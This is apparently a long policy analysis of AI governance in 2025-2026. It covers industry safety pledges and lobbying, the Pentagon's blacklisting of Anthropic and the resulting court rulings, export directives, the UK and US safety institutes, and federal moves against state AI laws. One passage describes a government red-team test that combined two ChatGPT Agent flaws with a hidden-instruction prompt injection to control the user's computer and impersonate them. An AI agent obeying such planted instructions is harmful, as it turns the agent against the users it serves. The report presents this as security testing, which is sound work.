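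Signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the act. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and said it would focus on whether they followed the code. A company that refuses must find another way to show that it meets the same legal duties, and can expect more questions. Most leading developers thought this was reason enough to sign.

Mark Zuckerberg drafted the White House accord a year after Meta's refusal, so the company was not opposed to all pledges. It may object more to a regulator setting the terms of safety promises than to making them.

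### Lobbying against AI laws

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued in August 2024 that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. Wiener replied that the bill would require large developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, which they had already promised to do. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after getting some, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

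A company can reasonably support a practice but oppose a law requiring it, because the law may be badly written or expose the company to lawsuits. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people would use them. He did not rely on the companies' pledges.

OpenAI came closer to using pledges to hold off law in an August 2025 letter to Newsom. It suggested that California treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. A voluntary signature would have replaced a state duty. OpenAI said it wanted to avoid conflicting rules. The EU's code does at least have a law behind it, but a testing agreement with the American safety institute does not.

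Companies and investors can also fight laws without offering any pledge. In the same month, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new political fund, Leading the Future. It had more than $100 million to spend on elections, and its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. This spending shows that some in the industry want fewer state laws, but not that pledges hold those laws off.

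### The Senate bill and the White House accord

In September 2026, while the accord was taking shape, the US Senate was considering rules that would have gone much further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from Senate negotiators that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

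Another bill, from Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, would have required safety testing before companies released new models. Belmore (2026), in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*, reported on 24 September that Warner planned to ask the Senate to pass it that day. A senator can ask to pass a bill without a formal vote, but a single objection blocks the request. On 1 October Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reported that a Republican objection had blocked Warner's request. The objection therefore came within five days of the accord, and perhaps on the same day.

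The Senate was in difficulty before the companies signed anything, so the pledge may not have forestalled a law, even though it looks that way. On 11 September, before Zuckerberg began circulating his draft, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators disagreed over how far the main bipartisan bill should go. On the morning of the signing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled and that senators might not even introduce a bill before the election.

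The companies had spent about a week preparing the accord, so news of it could still have influenced some senators before the signing. The news could also have made existing disagreements harder to resolve. But the senator who objected to Warner's bill may have opposed mandatory testing anyway, and one objection is weak evidence of how the other 99 senators would have voted.

The Senate's activity may also have encouraged the accord, even if the accord did nothing to stop that activity. The model by Maxwell and colleagues predicts that companies will pledge more when they fear a law. That summer's break-ins by AI agents increased the pressure on both Congress and the companies.

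A senator who dropped earlier support for mandatory testing because of the accord would be better evidence of forestalling. Lobbying records could also help if they showed companies citing their new auditors as a reason to reject a bill. California's proposal to require audits offers a useful test, because a company that has already hired a competent auditor should find the law fairly cheap to obey. If such a company still opposes the law and offers the accord as a substitute, that would be much stronger evidence of forestalling than the timing of the Senate objection.

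## What happened when the US government pressed one company

In 2026 the US government twice used existing powers against Anthropic. In February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its AI model, Claude, and blacklisted the company when it refused. In June the Commerce Department sought more limits rather than fewer, restricting who could use two of Anthropic's newest models. The February dispute is the clearest test so far of the claim that safeguards fail when a government wants them removed, and court records describe it in unusual detail.

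### Two limits on paper

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick and strike a target without a human decision.

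The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company the agreement worth up to $200 million.

Even before anyone asked to change the contract, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits and could not see how the department used Claude. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the monitoring could not interrupt the model. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a contractor or a leak.

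### What Anthropic refused and why

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove all but two restrictions, and the public quarrel was about those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to early March. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could be very grave. He objected to surveillance partly over reliability too, since Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address".

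A manufacturer is well placed to judge whether its product is reliable enough for a weapon, but it has no special authority to decide what surveillance the law should forbid. Anthropic therefore had a weaker case on surveillance, although it was free to refuse the work. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

### The government's case

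The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

Michael set out the security argument in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model might get worse as the company introduced new data, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

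Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer who has to phone a company for permission during an operation could fairly call it a veto.

In the second example, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad, and Michael took this as a sign that the company might make its software stop working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on media reports in the court record, identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Before the blacklisting, Amodei told the department that the company did not object to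 that use, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop it.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, puts its case more moderately. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he worries about the uncertainty when the maker of an essential system "reserves control over lawful military uses". That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to punish the supplier in other markets, as the government tried to do next.

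### The threat and the punishment

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which someone might sabotage or spy on government systems. Or he might instead obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

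The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Claude as too dangerous to use and the other treated it as too important to do without. They still made sense as bargaining, because Anthropic could lose either its government business or control of its terms.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

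Agencies obeyed quickly. The personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". More than a hundred corporate customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic told the court that if the measures stood in full, its 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Such a loss would be at least twenty times the most the Pentagon agreement could have paid in a year.

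The estimate came from a company asking a court for help, so it may be high. But Hegseth had described the punishment three days before he imposed it, and Anthropic refused anyway. This is evidence against the premise that a safeguard lasts only while breaking it would bring no net gain.

Hegseth's post announced a ban on all commercial activity, but government lawyers were not willing to defend a ban that broad. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's account of the litigation, reports that the Justice Department told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, an exception Hegseth's post did not mention.

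### The ruling in California

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, less than a month after Trump's post. Her order stopped the government from enforcing the wider punishment while the case continued, but it did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

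In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin decided nearly every claim for Anthropic but rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his powers as president. The law in this case, section 3252, arose from concerns in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems. It covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from certain sensitive systems. It does not let him ban the supplier from other agencies or from contractors' unrelated business.

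Judge Lin found that the government's security argument had largely failed. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

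According to the ruling, the government distrusted Anthropic mainly because the company had criticised it in public. In his memo, Michael complained of an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic to make an example of a critic, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government had also denied Anthropic the chance to respond beforehand.

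Officials also acted in ways that made their fear hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April, according to news reports in the record, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment and got into trouble only when it refused the contract term. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this, because it tied the designation to the term and came two days before Amodei publicly refused. But the press had already been covering the dispute for weeks, and Lin found no sign that anyone had mentioned a supply chain risk before the dispute became public, so the timing fits both explanations.

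Lin answered that the same limits had applied for two years while the government praised Anthropic. She also noted the government's claim that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. If officials believed that, signing the contract would not have removed the danger, so the refusal alone could not explain the punishment.

### The ruling in Washington

The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under it. In April that court refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a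 conflict.

The judges were divided when they heard the case in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the government.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law has a broader definition than section 3252, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The majority held that this met the definition. Katsas accepted that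 Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

In response to evidence that Anthropic cannot change an installed model, the majority argued that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one forever. This is a fair point about dependence on a supplier, but it applies to every company that trains AI models. The department also tests new versions, partly to catch changes made through training.

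The refusals are also less alarming than they first appear. Lin examined one case, in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no evidence that anyone at the agency suspected malice or even negligence.

The majority also thought courts should leave such judgements to the executive. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Katsas did not require Hegseth to study every possible use of Claude by every contractor before excluding it. On free speech, the majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported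 more regulation of AI.

Henderson's dissent was about the word "manipulate", which appears in the statute beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She therefore read it to mean hostile and deceptive acts, as Congress's debates also suggested. In her view, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow.

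She also warned that, under the majority's reading, any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" becomes a risk once the department finds them unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, quotes this warning. The association has members to protect, but it is right that a law Congress wrote with spies and saboteurs in mind now also covers a disagreement about terms of use.

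| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of a hearing beforehand | Unlawful | Harmless or justified by urgency, since Anthropic had a hearing afterwards |
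| Result | Designation set aside; wider bans blocked | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain stands |

Both courts could be right about what the statutes mean. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Their accounts of why the government acted are much harder to reconcile.

That disagreement also affects what can be learned from the case about safeguards. If Lin is right, a company that refused quietly might have lost only the contract. If the D.C. Circuit is right, refusing the term was enough to get the company blacklisted, however politely it refused. The second account is more worrying for anyone who wants suppliers to keep their own limits, because staying quiet would not protect a company that refused to drop one.

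### Since September

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it. Morse notes that the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

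For now, the government can still exclude Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the department. The courts have blocked the ban across the rest of the government and the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic, which threatened the company most. The first relief came within weeks, but neither court could make the Pentagon accept the two limits, and Anthropic did not ask for that.

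### What the Pentagon's other suppliers accepted

Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" covered all the department's contracts for AI services, so OpenAI, Google and xAI faced the same demand as Anthropic. A supplier signing a new contract had to accept the term, persuade the department to make an exception or give up the sale. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns.

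OpenAI tied its limits to existing laws and policies. For uses that the law already forbids, these limits may have much the same effect as Anthropic's terms. But they do not address Amodei's main worry about surveillance, which was that AI makes possible a kind of monitoring that Congress never considered and so never prohibited. If the law becomes more permissive, OpenAI's limits may too.

In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, and his criticism is not entirely fair. OpenAI's cloud filters can block requests that violate the limits it kept, while Anthropic had stricter limits but could enforce them only through its contract.

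The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes those filters legally awkward. If a supplier poses a risk whenever it can stop a product from working as the department wants, a company that filters requests while the military is using the model seems to fit the definition at least as well as Anthropic did. The government has not designated OpenAI, presumably because it finds the company's terms acceptable, but OpenAI now negotiates knowing that the Pentagon could do so.

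Henderson saw the same problem for whichever company replaces Anthropic. She wrote in her dissent that that company can "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Google and xAI had fewer commitments to defend. Google had dropped its weapons and surveillance pledge about a year before Hegseth's order. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, alongside former military leaders and 149 former judges, but both companies remained free to take the government work.

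### Did the limits survive?

Anthropic still refuses to sell Claude for either use, but the Pentagon does not have to accept its conditions. The department adopted its preferred term for all suppliers, found at least one leading developer willing to replace Anthropic, and won a ruling that lets it exclude a company for refusing.

Anthropic's refusal moved the work to a supplier with different limits, which supports the part of the pessimistic claim about the market as a whole. Refusing may also have had an indirect benefit, because the Pentagon had to state its demands publicly and judges had to examine its reasons. Neither would have happened if Anthropic had quietly signed.

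The case gives less support to the idea that companies always give way when enough money is at stake. Anthropic risked losing billions to keep two contract terms that it could not monitor. But it had privately dropped most of its restrictions before the dispute began, so a count of public confrontations would include one firm refusal and leave out the earlier concessions.

There is no public evidence that the Pentagon planned to use Claude for mass surveillance or for weapons that fire on their own. It demanded the freedom to do anything lawful, which an organisation might want simply to avoid negotiating over each new use. The case therefore shows that the government could remove a limit from its contracts, but not whether removing it led to any harm. Much of the evidence on that would be classified.

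### The export control directive

The second case began on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model. A Commerce Department directive required a licence before foreign nationals could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the directive did not cover. It probably had little choice, since an online service seldom knows its users' nationality. The directive ended on 30 June.

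The department's power over exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the department's regulations, even releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in California can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Officials can also tell a single company that it needs a licence, without first publishing a rule for the whole industry.

These powers are better suited to goods, designs and computer code than to an AI model that runs on its developer's own servers, because a person who sends Claude a question receives an answer, not a copy of the model. The department's older guidance generally treated such remote use of software as a service rather than an export, so a company could have argued that it was exporting nothing. The government could have replied that the answers might contain dangerous technical knowledge.

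A company would find such an order hard to fight. The act exempts export decisions from most of the ordinary law on administrative procedure, including the right to have a court set aside an arbitrary decision. Anthropic relied partly on that right when it won in California. A company could still bring constitutional claims, but those take time. Lin's first order came 17 days after Anthropic sued, which was quick for a court, but the export directive lasted only 18 days.

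The department did not publish its reasons, so the dispute over the risk is hard to judge. There are plausible arguments for a restriction. Mythos models are useful for cybersecurity, and in April Anthropic had offered one for defensive work after briefing senior officials on it. A model that helps defenders find weaknesses may also help attackers, and the government might have wanted time to examine the danger before foreign intelligence services could use the model.

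But nationality is a crude measure of danger. If Fable 5 could help an ordinary criminal break into a hospital's computers, the directive would not have stopped an American from using it that way. Yet it covered foreign researchers and engineers who wanted the model for harmless work. A published explanation would have shown whether the department was worried about the models themselves or about particular users, and might have shown what had changed by 30 June.

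As an example of a government adding a safeguard, the directive stands out mainly for its speed. No pledge has produced a result against a company's wishes so quickly, and most regulators would take longer just to request documents.

However, it was a poor substitute for a rule. It applied to two models from one company, so another developer with an equally capable model had no duty to act. Nobody outside the government could learn from it which abilities would lead to a restriction, what evidence would lift one, or how to design the next model to avoid one. A safety law with a published threshold would have taken longer, but every developer would have known what to expect.

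The government's demands in the two episodes make more sense as attempts at control than as positions on safety, on which they seem to conflict. In February officials wanted a supplier to stop limiting what the military could do with a model, and in June they wanted to decide who else could have one. A government that sees AI as a source of national power has reason to want both.

### What two cases about one company cannot show

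Anthropic is an unusual company to generalise from. It told the court that dropping the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and it had enough other customers and investors to survive without the Pentagon. A developer that depended on military contracts, or whose staff cared less about the issue, might have signed in December. There would then have been no lawsuit, and the public might never have heard about the clause the company gave up.

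Both cases also occurred within five months under one administration, and involved officials who had come to dislike Anthropic. Trump called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Another president might have ended the contract without blacklisting the company, and Trump might have been gentler with a company he liked. Because both cases involve the same company, the effect of the safeguard can't be separated from the effect of the quarrel.

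The D.C. Circuit may still rehear the case, and a reversal would change how much the next supplier has to fear. Comparing each company's Pentagon AI contracts from before and after January 2026 would show more about the market than either ruling. If most suppliers had limits before Hegseth's order and lost them afterwards, state pressure would be the likely cause, but if most never had limits, the order would have removed little.

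## Safety institutes and AI laws when their own government changes course

Unlike Anthropic, which could take the Pentagon to court, a safety institute cannot sue its own ministry. If ministers change its job, cut its budget or keep its results secret, its staff can only comply or resign. Laws should be better protected, because a government that wants to weaken one usually has to persuade a legislature or a judge. Governments in Washington, London and Brussels have all changed course on AI safety since 2025, which tests how well both institutes and laws hold up.

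### How the institutes get access to models

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but it has no legal power to demand them. It relies on developers' goodwill, and changing this would take legislation, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The American institute, CAISI, works under written agreements. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it added agreements with three more companies.

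NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes the testing in its announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Officials can examine a model before and after its release. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what a model can do instead of how often it refuses. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can be classified. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

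Neither institute can order a company to delay a model or fix a flaw. NIST describes the benefit as "voluntary product improvements", and its announcement gives no example of a company delaying or cancelling a release because of a test.

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes much more of its work than CAISI does. One study on its website measured how far openly available models lag behind the leading closed ones in hacking ability. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, but two recent Chinese models were only four to seven months behind. CAISI published a critical evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, but the public learned about CAISI's work on American models mainly from the companies that made them.

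### A test that changed a safeguard

OpenAI described one such case in September 2025. That July, CAISI had tested ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and use a computer for a person, and had found two previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI's other defences seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker, but CAISI's staff combined the flaws with a trick that makes an AI agent follow an attacker's hidden instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

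The institute's skill clearly mattered here, because OpenAI had missed the attack. But a repair that takes a day is easy for a company to make and protects its own customers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, and these may have been similarly easy to fix. A finding that justified a six-month delay would be a much harder test of whether companies listen to an institute that cannot compel them.

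### New names and new jobs in 2025

In February 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and dropped its work on bias. Kraus points out that this broke a 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation.

The American institute's mission changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kraus notes that its new duties included guarding American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. That duty could conflict with its role as an inspector. If CAISI published evidence that an American model was dangerous, it would give foreign regulators a reason to impose the kind of restriction it is supposed to prevent.

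The administration has since renamed it again, and no legislature voted on this change or the earlier ones. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

### The executive order on review before release

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a restricted group access to its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then briefly considered going beyond voluntary testing. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, as saying that future models with security implications might be released only "after they've been proven safe".

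The executive order that followed was much milder. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, and the signed order allows up to 30. The signed order also adds the commerce secretary to the officials who must be consulted.

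The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out a three-step process. A developer asks the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The two then jointly choose which partners get early access.

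The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the order. The order does not name CAISI, although NIST had described it a month earlier as the industry's main contact in government for testing. Choosing the NSA is defensible because it has far more experience of cyberattacks than CAISI, but the choice moves the key judgement to an agency that publishes very little.

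Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the system voluntary in form but the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) objects that a review only lets officials and companies exchange information, while accountability also needs transparency, standards and a way to judge whether a company has met them. The organisation runs self-regulation schemes for other industries and would like to see one for AI, but its distinction between review and accountability is sound.

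By July the administration appeared to be using the third step vigorously. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a shift of power from the technology companies to the government. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases. Both accounts could be true, because a government can influence who gets early access to a model without approving its public release.

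The unpublished rules for the review might settle the matter. The administration finalised them in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Seventeen days without American models

In September 2026 the British institute lost access to new models because of a decision in Washington. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report of 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. An official gave two reasons: the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and OpenAI and Anthropic are "American companies".

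Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demand over two contract terms in February, but it seems to have gone along with this request. It gave up little by complying, and it said it was working with the government to expand access to other countries.

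The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that the administration had dropped the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute got its access back after 17 days but can no longer take it for granted.

The American request had some merit, because a model that can find thousands of vulnerabilities could be used against American networks if it leaked, and every extra organisation with a copy adds some risk. But Britain is a close ally with a well-regarded institute, and the policy left it unable to check models that British companies might soon use.

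A British law requiring companies to submit their models would help only partly. It could give the institute access before a British launch by making testing a condition of selling in Britain, but it could not easily make an American company hand over a model any earlier if the US government objected. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should depend less on early access. They would like it to help build a British AI-testing industry and to research subjects such as how to trace what AI agents do. Helping to build the industry would need ministers to widen the institute's job again.

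### What protects an institute's findings

Three things could protect an institute from its own government: a statute that sets out its job, funding that ministers cannot easily withdraw, and a right to publish. The British institute has no statutory independence and is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff work for the minister. The American institute belongs to an agency inside the Commerce Department, and the department created it without a statute of its own.

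| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Power to demand models | None | None |
| Budget | About eight times the American one | $10 million a year |
| Leadership in late 2026 | Has a director | No permanent director |
| Publication | Regular | Stopped publishing its research |

ABC News reports that CAISI's director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent institute is now also CAISI's acting director. In August, members of Congress started asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

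Critics of that arrangement fear that officials could alter or withhold findings to please the industry. Nobody has produced an example of an altered finding, but if an institute publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether findings have been withheld.

The British institute has had a better year. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) reported that the government announced a further £120 million ($161 million) for it in October 2026. The American institute would need 16 years to receive that much. A month later, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about companies using AI to build their next models. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs, including its warning that AI might eventually improve itself without human involvement, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).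 His office published the letter the same day.

But Burnham chose to publish the warning. A prime minister who found it inconvenient could have kept it private, and the institute's staff would have had no right to release it. Britain has solved this problem for its official economic forecasts by giving the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces them, a statutory duty to publish its reports and complete discretion over how it produces them. A similar law for AI testing would need exceptions for details that could help an attacker, but it could require the institute to say that it had tested a model and whether it had found a serious problem.

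### Did a narrower job keep the institutes alive?

Defenders of the changes argue that an institute concerned with cyberattacks and biological weapons has more political support than one that also studies bias. The argument is strongest in the United States, where, according to Kraus, some Republicans believe "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Trump kept the American institute when he revoked Biden's AI order, and it later signed testing agreements with more companies than it had under Biden.

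The British record also supports this defence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute highly effective and point out that it has drawn technical experts into government for less than the private sector pays. Other institutes, including the American one, use its free testing software. It kept working on the gravest dangers, so other public bodies and universities could do most of the research it gave up.

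Both institutes narrowed their work in 2025, and by late 2026 only the British one was still publishing and had a larger budget on the way. A narrower job may have helped the American institute, CAISI, survive, but it did not bring money, stable leadership or freedom to publish, which depended on what political leaders wanted. Some people told the Associated Press that moving closer to the president could still bring CAISI more prominence and funding. That is possible, but it would also make CAISI's results even easier for him to control.

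### The federal attempt to displace state AI laws

The Trump administration has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI, and most of those attempts needed somebody else's agreement. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Six weeks later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Republican leaders then tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

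Trump signed his own order on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Under the US Constitution, only valid federal law overrides a state law, and federal agencies can make binding rules only where Congress has given them the power. The order therefore relied on lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money, and called for a bill to override state AI laws, which the Senate had refused to do.

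States kept passing laws anyway. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois approved a stricter law in 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as planned.

The administration had more success with Colorado, whose AI Act aimed to prevent discrimination when companies use AI to decide matters such as hiring and lending. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the act. The following month, before any court had ruled on whether the act was lawful, Colorado's legislature replaced it with a narrower law due to take effect in January 2027.

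The lawsuit was only one factor. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the act in 2025 after businesses complained. Kraus notes that Governor Jared Polis, who had signed it in 2024, was supporting a federal moratorium on state AI laws by 2025. Federal pressure worked best where a state's leaders already doubted their own law, and California's leaders have shown no comparable doubts about SB 53.

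The threat to withhold money also has legal limits. During Trump's first term, federal courts blocked attempts to withhold grants from cities that would not help with immigration enforcement, partly because Congress had not attached that condition to the money. States could make the same argument about AI. Even a legally weak order may still discourage some bills, because a legislature may not want to spend years in court.

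In March 2026 the administration sent Congress an outline for a federal AI law. CSIS describes it as light-touch and says it would override existing and future state AI laws. Senate talks on a stricter bill, which would also have overridden state laws, stalled in September. By early December, Congress had not passed a general ban on state AI laws.

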